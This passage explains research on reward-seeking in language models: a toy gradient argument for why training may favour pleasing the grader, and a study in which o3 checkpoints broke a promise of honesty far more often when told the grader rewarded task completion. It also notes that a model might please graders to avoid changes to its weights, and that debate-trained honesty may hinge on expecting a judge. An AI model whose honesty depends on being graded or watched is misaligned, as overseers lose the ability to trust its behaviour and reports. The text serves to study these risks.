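The utility in this diagram is the one that training uses to score predictions. After deployment, the model still makes predictions, but often nobody measures the loss. An analyst who keeps the training utility in the diagram assumes that the model will still act as if it were maximising that utility, which is false for CoinRun agents on altered levels.

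### When training could select for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. They argue that working out what the grader rewards, and doing it, scores well in many different environments, so more reinforcement learning should make models more likely to find this strategy and rely on it.

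This is compatible with Turner's argument. Reward does not have to become a model's goal, but it can reinforce the pursuit of reward. How likely this is depends on how often the grader's preferences differ from the developers' intentions and how often the model already acts on its predictions of the grader's preferences.

Suppose a model follows the grader with probability p and the developers' intentions otherwise, and a sigmoid turns its single parameter into p. Both strategies earn 1 on most tasks, but on 2% of tasks the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, and only following the grader earns anything. The slope of the average reward is then

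0.02p(1 − p)

This is always positive, so with enough training the model comes to follow the grader almost all the time. With a step size of 1, reaching p = 0.5 takes about 660 steps from p = 0.1 and about 51,000 from p = 0.001. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, the slope is zero and training does not change p. In a real model, reasoning about graders might also have drawbacks, and developers would correct some of the grader's mistakes.

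### Testing models for reward-seeking

If a grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how closely their coding styles matched the grader's preference.

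The documents have to describe both preferences, because when they described only one authority's preference, models often assumed the others would agree. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please the user. The researchers tested the full method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please.

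They then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

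| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

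Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Changing the documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests.

They also review evidence from other laboratories. Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This result is better evidence than a written remark about graders because it indicates that the representation helped the model earn reward.

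These findings make it hard to argue that models trained on reward have no concept of reward, but they do not show that reward is a model's ultimate goal. A model might satisfy its grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights, and the test does not distinguish this from valuing reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and most of their tests involve coding. They can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training a released model would have.

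The main risk with debate is that a model's honesty could depend on expecting a judge. Irving and colleagues point out that a deployed system can answer without debating. A system that learned to answer truthfully because it expects a critic to expose its errors might answer differently when it believes no critic will reply. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a successful debater on documents in which critics check every answer and another on documents in which nobody does, then comparing how often each copy tells the truth.
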